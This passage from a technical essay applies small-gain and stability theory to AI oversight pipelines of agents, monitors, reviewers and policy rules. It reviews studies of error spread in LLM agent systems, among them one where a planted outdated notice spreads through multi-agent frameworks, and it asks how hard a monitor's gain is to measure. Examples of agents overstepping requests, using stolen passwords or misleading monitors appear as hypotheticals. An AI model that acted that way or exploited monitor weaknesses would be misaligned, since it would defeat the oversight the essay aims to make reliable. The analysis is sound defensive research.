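In the last row, both loop gains are below 1, but errors grow by about 4% per pass. One unit of error in the monitor returns as 0.60 through the agents and 0.504 through the policy rule, for a total of 1.104. Every loop in this pipeline goes through the monitor, so the spectral radius is below 1 exactly when the loop gains add up to less than 1. The stability limit is a gain of about 0.83. Raising the gain from 0.7 to 0.8 makes the lasting error almost five times as large, so a company that knew this gain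 only to within 0.1 could not tell a tolerable pipeline from an unstable one.

Many weak loops can violate the small-gain condition just as one strong loop can. If the agents are replaced with separate ones that each have a gain of 0.6 from the monitor and pass 0.1 of their own error back to it, each forms a loop with a gain of only 0.06. With the long loop unchanged, eight such agents bring the total to 0.984 and nine bring it to 1.044. This applies if the monitor's error is a count. If it is a rate averaged over all agents, each agent's influence falls as their number rises, and the total can stay the same. *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) treats networks of unknown or changing size as infinite. With linear gains, a spectral radius below 1 is still enough for stability in an infinite network, but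 some of the tests that work for any finite network no longer do.

A chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is zero and it always meets the small-gain condition. Adding a layer that receives errors but passes none on, such as an auditor whose reports nobody acts on, leaves the spectral radius unchanged because that layer isn't part of any loop.

### When it is enough to check each loop

The last row of the table assumed that the errors reaching the monitor add up. That is right if the agents' habits hide some dangerous commands from the monitor and a loose threshold lets through others. But both might let through the same commands. The monitor can miss each command only once, so its error then depends on whichever influence is larger. With the gains from the last row, the monitor's error would satisfy

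M = max(1, 0.60M, 0.504M)

which gives M = 1. The pipeline that was unstable when errors added up now doesn't amplify the disturbance at all.

Geiselhart and Wirth show that when each layer responds only to its worst input, the small-gain condition holds if and only if every loop that visits no layer twice has a gain below 1. This is because each error then has a single source, so we can trace the monitor's error back to one other layer, that layer's error back to another, and so on. With four layers, any trail of four or more steps must return to a layer it has already visited, so it contains a complete loop, and every complete loop shrinks the error. If layers add up their inputs instead, the trail branches at each layer with several inputs, and the total error can grow even though each contribution shrinks.

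In *Small gain theorems for large scale systems and construction of ISS Lyapunov functions* (2009), Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth use this distinction to explain why one earlier theorem needed the margin ρ and another did not. The theorem with the margin added the inputs, while the one without it took their maximum. This accounts for the difference, which had seemed to come from using Lyapunov functions.

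A sum can be replaced by a maximum if its terms are scaled up. For any positive numbers p, q and c, the sum p + q is at most the larger of (1 + c)p and (1 + 1/c)q. We can apply this bound to the monitor's two inputs with the original gains, whose spectral radius was 0.92. With c = 1, both loop gains double, to 0.60 and 1.008, and the pipeline fails the loop test although it is stable. With c = 1.5, they become 0.75 and 0.84, and it passes. *A small gain condition for interconnections of ISS systems with mixed ISS characterizations* (2010) shows that such a conversion is always possible, but finding the right weights requires information that would already determine whether the network is stable.

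Checking loops also becomes impractical as layers multiply, a problem that *Reduction of the small gain condition for large-scale interconnections* (2012) addresses. Four layers that all influence one another form 20 loops, and ten form about 1.1 million, whereas a computer can find the spectral radius of a ten-by-ten matrix in a fraction of a second. For an oversight pipeline with linear gains, adding the inputs is the sensible default because it is easier to compute and is the cautious assumption when nobody knows how much the misses overlap.

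### Gains that change with the size of the error

Nonlinear gains have no spectral radius, so the small-gain condition for them is that a pass through the gain matrix must shrink at least one layer's error whenever the errors are not all zero. For linear gains, this is equivalent to a spectral radius below 1.

Take two layers in which an error r in the first produces r in the second, and an error r in the second produces r² in the first. An error r in the first layer therefore returns as r². If it starts at 0.9, it returns as 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.43, and shrinks toward zero. If it starts at 1.1, it returns as 1.21, then 1.46, then 2.14. The small-gain condition, r² < r, holds only for errors below 1. Above 1 the theorem gives no guarantee, and if the layers respond as strongly as their gains allow, errors grow without limit. The unit of error is arbitrary, so an error of 1 could mean,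 for example, 50 wrong exceptions.

This loop can tolerate a steady outside disturbance of at most 0.25, well below the limit of 1 that a company might assume. Under a steady disturbance d in the first layer, the lasting error r must satisfy r = d + r². A disturbance of 0.2 leads to a lasting error of about 0.28, and one of 0.25 leads to 0.5. For any d above 0.25, the equation has no real solution, so the error never settles, even if it starts at zero.

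Even a loop that shrinks errors of every size may not be ISS, which is why the theorem needs its margin. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give the example

x1' = −x1 + x2(1 − e^(−x2)) + u

x2' = −x2 + x1(1 − e^(−x1)) + u

Both gains are r(1 − e^(−r)), which is always less than r, but the difference becomes tiny when errors are large. If both errors equal x, each changes at the rate u − xe^(−x), so a constant disturbance of u = xe^(−x) keeps them at x. For x = 10 that disturbance is about 0.0005, and if the errors start slightly above 10, the same disturbance makes them grow without limit. The loop would perform very well in a test with small errors, because the pull back towards zero is about 200 times as strong when both errors are 0.1 as when both are 10.

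### What the condition cannot tell

A pipeline that fails the small-gain condition may still be stable. Geiselhart and Wirth give a two-part example:

x1(t+1) = 1.5x1(t) + x2(t)

x2(t+1) = −2x1(t) − x2(t)

On its own, x1 grows by half at every step, so it isn't ISS and the classical theorem doesn't apply. But the two parts are stable together. Starting from (1, 0), they move to (1.5, −2), then (0.25, −1), then (−0.63, 0.5), and both eventually converge to zero. One could read x1 as the drift of an agent that gets steadily worse when left alone, and x2 as a monitor's response to it. Correcting such drift is a fairly ordinary reason for having a monitor, but the classical theorem can't account for this stabilizing effect because it treats everything one layer does to another as a disturbance.

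Geiselhart and Wirth's relaxed theorem can prove stability in the example because it applies their test to the connected system over several steps. After three steps, neither error can exceed 0.875 times the larger of the two starting errors, which is sufficient. As with a single layer, the test always succeeds for an exponentially ISS system if it covers enough steps. However, it requires analyzing the connected pipeline, so it loses the convenience of testing each layer separately.

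The small-gain condition also does not depend on the direction of a layer's response. Suppose one layer follows x1' = −x1 + 2x2 + d, where d is a steady disturbance, and the other follows x2' = −x2 + 2x1. Both gains are 2, the loop gain is 4, and the errors grow. If the second equation is instead x2' = −x2 − 2x1, the second layer opposes the first layer's error, and x1 settles at d/5. The gains are the same size in both cases, so the theorem certifies neither pair. This is a problem for oversight because a monitor that becomes much stricter whenever the agents drift has a large gain, yet that strong response is what corrects the drift, at least if the corrections arrive in time.

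*A Cyclic Small Phase Theorem* (2023) gives a counterpart to the small-gain theorem for linear systems, based on the timing of signals instead of their size. The phase of a layer describes how far the swings in its output run behind or ahead of those in its input. Roughly, a loop is stable if the phases around it add up to less than half a cycle in either direction, so layers that run ahead can offset one that lags a lot. The small-gain theorem's guarantee holds whatever the phases are, so it is useful when nobody knows whether a layer corrects an error or reinforces it.

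The condition can hardly be improved if only the gains are known. *Small gain theorems for general networks of heterogeneous infinite-dimensional systems* (2019) proves that for any set of gains that fails the condition when inputs add up, there are layers with those gains that are each ISS but unstable when connected. If the condition fails, the connected layers may therefore be unstable, and ruling that out requires knowing more about them than their gains.

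Engineers can plan how to respond if the test fails. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (2026) describes a method for data networks in which the traffic limits in one part have a circular dependency on the limits assumed elsewhere. At every control step, the operator computes a spectral radius. If it isn't below 1, the operator can widen the assumed limits, mark the combined guarantee as invalid, or fall back on a local guarantee that doesn't rely on the circular dependency. In the four-layer pipeline, the company's fallback could be to pause revisions to the policy rule, which cuts the long loop and leaves only the short one. With the gains from the last row of the table, the short loop has a gain of 0.60, so the pipeline would be stable again, and a unit disturbance would grow to 2.5.

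### Staying safe without settling

A pipeline can be safe without settling, like the one whose miss rate swings between 4% and 8% under a limit of 10%. Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026) prove a small-gain theorem for this kind of safety in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*. They describe safety with an indicator h, which is positive within the limits, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For the monitor, h could be 10 minus the miss rate in percent. In the swinging pipeline, h stays between 2 and 6, while a miss rate of 14% would make it −4.

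A system is input-to-state safe with respect to h if

h(x(t)) ≥ min(β(σ(x(0)), t), γ(inf ψ(w)), c)

Here σ measures how safe the starting state is, ψ measures how harmless the outside input w is, inf ψ(w) is the lowest value of ψ(w) so far, and c is a constant that is zero or negative. Both β and γ are zero when their first argument is zero or positive, and negative when it is negative. As time passes, β rises towards zero. This gives a lower bound on h, whereas ISS gives an upper bound on the error. The system may cross the boundary, but only as far as an unsafe starting state, a disturbance or the constant c allows.

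When layers are connected, the floor for each layer also depends on the indicators of the others, through gains that are again zero as long as the other layer is within its limits. The small-gain condition is that around every loop that visits no layer twice,

γ12(γ23(… γr1(s))) > s for every s < 0

Since s is negative, "greater than s" means closer to zero, so a shortfall must be smaller when it returns through the loop. With a loop gain of 0.75, a monitor that is 4 points over its limit causes itself a further shortfall of at most 3 points.

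This is weaker than a stability condition because it does not restrict positive values of h. Wang and colleagues point out that it applies only near the safety boundary. Two earlier safety theorems required the loop to shrink values on both sides of the boundary. A third had a condition much like the new one but required each layer to have a function whose rate of change meets certain conditions. The new theorem needs only bounds on how h develops over time.

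For the coding pipeline, the doubtful assumption is that a layer within its limits does no harm to the others. A monitor with a miss rate of 9% still misleads the reviewers. The company would have to account for that effect in the constant c, and if c is large, the guarantee allows large violations. The theorem also takes the minimum over a layer's inputs, so only the worst input counts. Checking the loops separately is therefore enough here, but a monitor whose shortfalls from the agents and the policy rule add up would first need a conversion like the one above.

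Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to groups of moving robots that must avoid obstacles and one another. Each robot follows its commanded velocity until something comes too close, and is then pushed away with a force that grows as the gap shrinks, like a spring that works only under compression. These "half-spring" controllers had already worked in experiments, but the researchers found no earlier proof of when they are safe, and there are counterexamples for some settings. Their analysis requires the robots to start reacting to one another well before they reach the minimum distance, and earlier still in larger groups. If the push between robots is half as strong as the push from obstacles, three robots must start reacting at more than 2.5 times the minimum distance, and ten robots at more than six times.

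## Whether language-model layers have a measurable gain

The four-layer pipeline ran on invented gains. To apply the small-gain theorem to a real one, a company would have to establish four things about every layer:

1. A single number describes the layer's error, and the distance between two such numbers means something.
2. The layer recovers when the other layers stop sending it errors.
3. The errors it receives have a bounded effect, at every level they could reach.
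4. Zero error is a resting state, so a layer that has no error and receives none stays that way.

The pipeline is then stable if the gains around the loops are small enough. For a motor or a water tank, engineers can usually derive these properties from the machine's equations. Nobody has usable equations for what a language model does with a prompt, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

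### Distances between texts, and error rates

The difference between miss rates of 5% and 10% is easy to interpret. Many experiments on language models in loops instead measure how far apart two texts are.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, ran two loops that each fed the output of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 back to it as input 50 times. Both loops started from the same sentence about music connecting people. An embedding model turned each version into a vector, and Tacheny scored the similarity between vectors on a scale adjusted to match human judgements. In the first loop, the prompt asked for a slightly more fluent paraphrase. Each version scored between 0.82 and 0.95 against the one before it, and similarity to the original sentence levelled off near 0.75. In the second, the prompt asked for a summary and then a complete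 negation of its main idea. Successive versions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.6, and they wandered without forming a cluster. The same model can therefore behave like a stable or an unstable system, depending on the prompt.

The paraphrases did not settle completely. At the middle of three clustering settings, nine of the last 30 versions were outliers from their cluster. Tacheny also doesn't claim to have proved stability. Classical theorems assume conditions such as a Lipschitz bound, which, much like a linear gain, limits how much a system's output can change per unit of change in its input. Tacheny writes that these conditions "cannot be verified for prompt-driven text transformations", because the model is a black box and the vectors are only a projection of the text.

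Whether a loop settles can also depend on the choice of distance. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds and counted the character edits between versions. The texts fell into a two-step cycle, in which each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. On a score where 1 means that versions two rounds apart are identical, Llama 3 70B reached 0.60 and Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.86. A text that never changed would also score 1, but the odd-numbered versions clustered together and so did the even-numbered ones, which is evidence of a cycle. The cycle persisted when they picked one of four prompts at random each round and when they alternated between four models. It also appeared when models polished text or translated it back and forth.

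The two alternating versions mean nearly the same thing, so a measure of meaning like Tacheny's would probably show a fixed point where the edit count shows a cycle. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) reports that when a newer model, GPT-5.5, repeatedly refined the abstracts of machine-learning papers, its edits shrank roughly exponentially. The texts stopped changing altogether when the output was deterministic, but small changes continued with the usual randomness.

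A monitor that keeps repeating the same wrong verdict counts as settled under all of these distances, so none of them is quite suitable for an oversight pipeline. Scores for a particular property are closer to what is needed. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models rewrote one another's texts in a chain, and scores for toxicity, positivity and difficulty moved towards equilibrium values. That study estimated the equilibrium by regressing final scores on initial ones. The slope is the share of a starting difference that survives the chain, which the β term in the ISS definition bounds.

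The natural score for a monitor is its rate of mistakes on cases with known answers, but a rate leaves out which mistakes occur. Two groups of agents might each overstep in 15% of their actions, one through crude deletions and the other through stolen passwords. The monitor receives the same rate of oversteps from both groups, but it may catch nearly all of the deletions and almost none of the stolen passwords.

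### Recovery, and the level a layer recovers to

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, come close to measuring recovery directly. They gave small models C++ programs from programming contests and had them find and fix bugs, round after round, without tests and without any record of earlier rounds. Hidden tests then showed whether each version was correct. This gives two rates, the share r of faulty versions that a round repairs and the share d of correct versions that it breaks. If both stay constant, the share p of faulty programs follows

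p(t+1) = (1 − r)p(t) + d(1 − p(t)) = (1 − r − d)p(t) + d

This equation has the same form as the one for the monitor's exception list. Each round multiplies what remains of the starting error by 1 − r − d, and p settles at d/(r + d).

Starting from correct programs and making one small edit per round with some randomness in its output, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite repaired 2.0% of faulty versions per round (r = 0.020) and broke 21.6% of correct ones (d = 0.216). The equation becomes p(t+1) = 0.764p(t) + 0.216, so a fully correct set of programs would be 22% faulty after one round, 38% after two and 51% after three, eventually approaching 92%. The effect of the starting error rate fades fairly quickly, but the rate settles at a very high level. When the model rewrote the whole file each time, it broke only 1.5% of correct versions per round and repaired 0.3% of faulty ones. The faulty share would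 still approach 83%, but far more slowly.

The error rate can therefore stay at zero only if d is exactly zero. Wang-Lin and colleagues used two small models without a test suite, and a current model with one would surely do much better. But even a fixer that repairs 10% of faulty versions and breaks 0.1% of correct ones settles at about 1% faulty. The realistic target is practical stability, with d/(r + d) as an estimate of the constant error that remains.

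The experiment also shows that an intervention can reduce d to zero but stop repairs too. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in the internal activations of the second model, Qwen2.5 7B, that tracks whether the model treats code as buggy. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction stopped the model from editing at all. It then neither broke nor repaired any code, so r and d were both zero and p(t+1) = p(t). Like an exception list that nobody clears out, such a layer isn't ISS.

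Two findings count against describing the loop by one number. With deterministic output, some programs cycled forever between a correct version and a faulty one, so these programs never settled even where the average did. Gemini's repair rate was also nearly three times as high for programs that had started out correct as for those that had started out faulty, perhaps because new faults are easier to undo. Predicting the next version therefore takes more than knowing that the current one is faulty.

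A layer can also fail to recover even when it has the right information. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures don't give a recovery rate, because the sample excluded runs that recovered and succeeded. They do suggest that clean inputs alone may not clear the errors already in a layer.

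Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, measured recovery in a language model that corrects its own answers, using terms from control engineering. After each round, a detector gives the answer a severity score between 0 and 1. The score combines how much five sampled answers disagree, how unsure the model says it is, and whether each step follows from the one before. A loop has converged when the score changes by less than 0.05. It has overshot when a correction raises the score by more than 0.1, and it oscillates when an answer changes and then changes back. These are the results for GPT-4 on 440 reasoning problems:

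| Method | Final accuracy | Converged | Overshot | Oscillated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | – | – | – |
| Asking the model to reconsider | 61.2% | 48.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Self-Refine (general self-criticism) | 70.3% | 62.1% | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification (checking questions) | 73.6% | 71.4% | 13.9% | 8.4% |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8% | 81.2% | 8.2% | 3.6% |

CyberCorrect names the type of error in its request for a correction and restores the previous version if the severity score jumps. When Wu and colleagues removed the stopping rule, overshoot rose to 17.5% and oscillation to 10.3%, so the rule provides much of the damping.

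The overshoot figures depend on the detector's accuracy, since a correction that ruins an answer without raising the severity score doesn't count. On 100 problems with human ratings, the score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human judgements of severity, and the detector raised false alarms on 8.8% of error-free problems. A loop that sticks to a wrong answer also counts as converged. The figures don't measure gain, because nobody fed the loop errors of a known size to see how it responded. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe control theory as a vocabulary for design and offer no stability proofs.

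### Gains fitted to real runs

One set of experiments implies a gain, though the researchers don't present it that way. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in one agent's instructions, and tracked how many of its fellow agents came to rely on it. They tested six common frameworks for multi-agent systems. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some set-ups with reviewers.

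They then fitted a model to the spread. Let s be the probability that an agent relies on the notice, b the chance that it picks the notice up in one round from an agent that already does, and δ the chance that it drops the notice in one round. For an agent that reads one other agent, whose probability is s′, the model is

s(t+1) = (1 − δ)s(t) + (1 − s(t))bs′

While s is small, this is close to (1 − δ)s(t) + bs′, which settles at (b/δ)s′. The gain for small errors is therefore b/δ:

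| How the agents are connected | b | δ | Implied gain b/δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a central hub | 0.67 | 0 | None |
| In successive layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 184 |
| In layers, with links inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.020 | 43 |
| All to all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 15 |

Xie and colleagues derive a criterion for early growth, bρ(A) > δ, where A records which agent reads which and ρ(A) is its spectral radius. Dividing by δ gives (b/δ)ρ(A) > 1, where (b/δ)A is the gain matrix. So their criterion for growth is that the small-gain condition fails.

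These gains are far above 1, but they apply only to small errors, because a probability can't exceed 1. The full equation's steady-state value is s = bs′/(bs′ + δ). With the all-to-all figures, an agent ends up relying on the notice 60% of the time if it reads a colleague who does so 10% of the time, and 94% of the time if the colleague always does. Two such agents reading each other would settle at 93%. Zero is also an equilibrium in this model, because an agent that never meets the notice never adopts it, but even the smallest error moves the pair away from zero.

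The true gains may well be lower. The notice stayed in the first agent's instructions throughout, so the inputs never became clean, and a recovery rate near zero is unsurprising. The rate δ is also hard to estimate from runs in which nearly every agent adopts the notice and few drop it, and when δ is small, small errors in it change b/δ a lot. Still, δ would have to be about fifteen times larger in the all-to-all case to bring the gain down to 1. The agents were also passing messages to one another rather than monitoring one another, and a monitor that receives only commands, like the one in Claude Code, may well be harder to mislead.

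### Bounds that theory assumes

Some recent theory gets round the missing equations by treating whatever a language model gets wrong as a disturbance of limited size. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey systems such as vehicles and power grids, in which a language model now and then adjusts the settings of a fast conventional controller. They write a setting as

θ = θ* + e

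where θ* is the ideal setting and e is the error, including any hallucination. They assume a limit on the probability that e exceeds any given size. They also assume that the controller has a Lipschitz constant L, so that an error e changes its output by at most L|e|. If the controller is ISS against such changes, the whole system has a lasting error that scales with the bound on e and with the time between calls to the model.

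Suppose a language model sets the flagging threshold in the coding pipeline at 0.70 when 0.62 would be right. If each 0.01 of threshold changes the miss rate by at most half a percentage point, the mistake raises the miss rate by at most four points. The limit on the error e and the constant L are assumptions, both here and in the survey. Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem", and say that related surveys all lack a bound on the model's error.

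A limit that holds only with high probability is also less likely to hold across many calls than on a single one. If each call independently has a 1% chance of an error above the limit and the company calls the model once a week, it has about a 40% chance of at least one such error within a year.

The approach suits vehicles better than oversight. A vehicle has a conventional inner controller with proven properties, whereas a coding agent is a language model with no such controller inside it. More importantly, a disturbance is supposed to come from outside the system. If one limit on the monitor's error holds however badly the agents behave, then the monitor's gain from the agents is zero, and no error can circulate between them. A company needs to find out whether such a limit exists, so it can't start by assuming one.

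Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, include feedback between modules. They study agents that work through several modules, such as an online shop's payment and shipping services, and ask how errors in predicting one module affect predictions for the others. A matrix B holds each module's effect on every other module, and errors accumulate as I + B + B² + …, the same kind of sum that Dashkovskiy and colleagues used for gains. As with gains, the sum is finite if the spectral radius of B is below 1. The accumulated error grows without limit if B has an eigenvalue that equals 1 or has an absolute value above 1, and the errors have some component along the corresponding eigenvector.

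The entries of B have signs, so the result depends on whether modules correct or reinforce each other's errors, a difference that gains don't capture. Suppose each of two modules passes on 0.9 of the other's error. The spectral radius is 0.9, and in the worst case the accumulated error is ten times the original. If the second module instead responds with −0.9, the spectral radius is still 0.9, but the accumulated error is about 0.74 times the original.

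B is a given in the theorem, and Song and Cai don't estimate it for any real agent system. They test the idea on an artificial model, varying the depth of the dependencies between modules. The disadvantage of a predictor that ignores causes rose unevenly, from 3.39 at depth 1 to 4.24 at depth 8, with a drop to 3.31 at depth 6. Depth is also an odd thing to vary, because if the dependencies form no loops, the spectral radius is zero at every depth and the test never comes near the threshold of 1.

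### Why an error amplification factor is not a gain

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known measurements of error amplification. It compares teams of agents with a single agent across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, with matched computing budgets. It reports that errors grow 17.2-fold (95% interval 14.3 to 20.1) when agents work independently and a final step only joins their outputs, and 4.4-fold (3.8 to 5.0) when a central coordinator checks their work. Both factors are relative to a single agent, so they are not necessarily the gain of a layer. If they were, both kinds of team would look highly unstable.

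Kim and colleagues define the factor as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in the agents' logs. They also divide the team's rate of failed tasks by the single agent's, and put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their pooled success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and almost exactly 1 for agents with a coordinator. A large factor therefore corresponds to only a small increase, if any, in how often tasks fail. In their regression, the factor by itself was not a significant predictor of performance (p = 0.66).

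Even the plainer ratio compares two ways of organizing agents, whereas a gain describes how one layer responds when another gets worse. Suppose a single agent fails on 50% of tasks and a team fails on 60%, a ratio of 1.2. The gain from members to team would be zero if the team failed on 60% of tasks however many mistakes its members made, and 2 if each extra percentage point of error among the members added two points to the team's failure rate. The ratio is consistent with both cases, and telling them apart would require changing the members' error rate on purpose. Kim and colleagues didn't do that, and they use one factor per team structure for all six benchmarks, so we can't tell from their figures how the response changes with the size of the error.

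The difference is especially clear for the independent agents, which never read one another's work and receive nothing back from the final step. A chain without feedback always passes the small-gain condition, yet this one has the largest amplification factor.

### Measuring one gain

To measure a gain, a company has to make one layer worse by a known amount and watch another. Suppose it wants the monitor's gain from the agents. It runs the agents in two conditions, one in which 5% of their actions overstep what the user asked for and one in which 15% do. In each condition it checks 200 dangerous actions with known answers. The monitor misses 10% of them in the first condition and 16% in the second, perhaps because it takes earlier bad actions in a session as precedent. The estimated gain is

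(0.16 − 0.10) / (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.6

The standard error of the difference in miss rates is

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.16 × 0.84/200) ≈ 0.0335

so the 95% interval for the difference is 0.06 ± 0.066. Dividing by 0.10 gives an interval for the gain from about −0.06 to 1.26. The company can't certify a gain below 1 with this test, and it can't even rule out that the agents have no effect on the monitor. More cases narrow the interval, but only with the square root of their number:

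| Dangerous actions per condition | 95% interval if the estimate is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 200 | −0.06 to 1.26 |
| 540 | 0.20 to 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.32 to 0.88 |
| 8,600 | 0.50 to 0.70 |

With 540 cases per condition, the interval barely stays below 1. But if the true gain is 0.6, half of such tests will give an estimate above 0.6 and fail to show that the gain is below 1. Succeeding four times out of five takes about 1,100 cases per condition. If one action in twenty is dangerous, collecting that many from ordinary work would mean labelling 22,000 actions per condition, so the company would almost certainly have to plant them. Anthropic's test of real overstepping had 52 cases. The limit is also 1 only if everything else in the loop has a gain of 1 or less. In the four-layer pipeline, the monitor's gain from the agents had to stay below about 0.83. Showing that with an estimate of 0.6 takes roughly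 1,700 cases per condition, even if the other gains are known exactly.

The company could narrow the interval with less testing by raising the agents' error to 35% instead of 15%. If the monitor's misses rise in proportion, to 28%, then 200 cases per condition give an interval from about 0.35 to 0.85. But the company would then have to assume that misses rise in a straight line as the agents' error goes from 5% to 35%, and none of its measurements support that.

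The length of the test matters too, because a gain describes lasting error. The monitor with the exception list had a gain of 0.5 from the reviewers' wrong rulings. A test that increased those rulings for one week would have given 0.1, and one that did so for four weeks would have given 0.3. But during a long test the company may revise the monitor, and the result would then describe a layer that no longer exists. With human reviewers, the test would also have to hold the caseload steady, since their accuracy may depend on it.

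Suppose the company has done all this and knows that the average slope is 0.6. That is still weaker than the bound in the theorem, which must hold at every level of input. The two measurements lie on the line

misses = 7% + 0.6 × agents' error

but they would look the same if the monitor's misses jumped to 16% as soon as the agents' error reached 7%, and then stayed there. At 7% the line predicts 11.2%, so it is not a bound. To cover the jump, the company can keep the constant at 7% and raise the gain to 9/7, or about 1.3, which no longer passes the test. Or it can keep the gain at 0.6 and raise the constant to 11.8%, which saves the guarantee but makes it permit more misses.

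The bound must also hold for every mix of errors of a given size, but a test measures only the average over the mix the company planted. If agents overstepped in 15% of their actions, always by using stolen passwords, and the monitor missed 60% of those actions, a bound with a constant of 7% would need a gain of about 3.5 to cover that case. The company would need separate tests for each kind of error it can think of. Testing three kinds of error at five levels, with 1,100 cases for each combination, would require 16,500 dangerous actions with known answers for one entry in the gain matrix.

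It is reasonable to assume that the monitor never misses fewer dangerous actions when the agents make more errors of the same kind. Under that assumption, a result at one level of agent error is also an upper limit for all lower levels, apart from sampling error. The 16% measured at an agent error of 15% would then be an upper limit for everything below 15%, including the jump at 7%. It would not apply to a week in which a bad model upgrade pushes the agents' error to 40%.

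## Corrections that come late or push too hard

A gain measures how strongly one layer responds to another, but not how long the response takes. A correction based on old information can continue after the error has gone and create a new error in the other direction. In the coding pipeline, the policy rule is most exposed to this problem because the company revises the flagging threshold using a log that is weeks old.

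### A threshold revised from an old log

Suppose the right threshold is 0.62 but the company has had it at 0.72 for some time, an error of 0.10. Every month the company works out from the incident log how far off the threshold was, and moves it back by a fixed share α of that error. Investigating incidents takes two months, so the log describes the threshold of two revisions ago. If e(t) is the error after t revisions and δ is the delay in revisions, then

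e(t+1) = e(t) − α e(t−δ)

with δ = 2. Take α = 0.3. The first three revisions all respond to the original error of 0.10, so each lowers the threshold by 0.03 and the error falls to 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01. The threshold is now almost right. But the fourth revision responds to the 0.07 in the log, lowers the threshold by another 0.021, and overshoots to −0.011. The error gets as far as −0.026 before the log catches up, and then the swings die out.

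With α = 0.8, the first three revisions each lower the threshold by 0.08. The second one already overshoots, and after the third the error is −0.14, worse than at the start. The swings then keep growing. Here are the errors in hundredths, with a third, gentler strength for comparison:

| Revision | α = 0.148 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
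| 2 | 7.0 | 4.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 1.0 | −14.0 |
| 4 | 4.3 | −1.1 | −15.6 |
| 6 | 2.4 | −2.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | −1.6 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| 13 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −32.0 |

If the log had been up to date, α = 0.8 would have cut the error to 0.02 after one revision and 0.004 after two.

### How strong a delayed correction can be

Between the strengths that settle and those that don't, there is one at which the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. Such a swing is like the shadow of a point that moves round a circle by an angle θ at each revision. In complex numbers, the point after t revisions is z^t, where z has length 1 and angle θ. Putting this into the equation and dividing by z^t gives

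z − 1 = −α z^(−δ)

The two sides must have the same length, so 2 sin(θ/2) = α. They must also point the same way. The left side points at the angle (π + θ)/2 and the right side at π − δθ, and the smallest θ that makes these equal is π/(2δ + 1). The limit on α is therefore

α = 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2))

The limit on α is 2 with no delay, 1 at a delay of one revision, 0.618 at two and 0.285 at five. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (Itkin, June 2026, heavily revised in September) proves that the loop is stable for every positive α below this limit and unstable for every α above it. At the limit, with a delay of δ revisions, a full swing takes 4δ + 2 revisions. A company that revises monthly from a two-month-old log would therefore see its threshold rise and fall over ten months, and few people would connect a swing that slow with the revisions that cause it.

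For long delays the limit is close to π/(2δ + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the safe strength. If a company starts revising the threshold every week to be more responsive, but the log is still eight weeks old, δ is now 8 and the limit on each revision drops from 0.618 to 0.18. More frequent revisions therefore do little good unless the evidence also arrives sooner.

A stable correction can still overshoot. Berezansky and Braverman (2009), in *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems*, quote a stricter limit for avoiding any oscillation:

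α ≤ δ^δ/(δ + 1)^(δ+1)

At a delay of two, this is 4/27, or about 0.148, which is less than a quarter of the stability limit. The error also eventually shrinks fastest at this strength, by a third per revision. At α = 0.3, the threshold first gets close to its target much sooner, but the swings that follow shrink by only about 19% per revision.

### The small-gain test compared with the exact limit

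The threshold stays wherever the company puts it, but many layers recover partly on their own, like the monitor that loses a fifth of its wrong exceptions each week. Itkin's model covers both cases. Each agent in the model holds a belief about some claim, expressed as a number. Some agents, the correctors, have verified evidence and always hold the true value. In each round, the other agents move part of the way towards their neighbours' beliefs. A verifier also pushes them towards the truth, but it responds to what they believed δ rounds earlier. Faulty agents may add a constant push in the wrong direction.

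If influence between agents is mutual, the equations for the whole group separate into independent patterns of error. In one pattern all agents might be wrong in the same direction, and in another half might be too high and half too low. Apart from the constant push, each pattern follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) − β x(t−δ)

where a is the share of the error that would survive a round without the verifier, and β is the strength of the delayed correction. For the threshold, a = 1. The exact limit on β comes from a 1994 theorem by S. A. Kuruklis, and at a delay of two it is

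β < ½(√(a² + 4) − a)

If a is between 0 and 1 for every pattern, the pattern that fades slowest has the lowest limit, so the whole group is stable whenever that pattern is.

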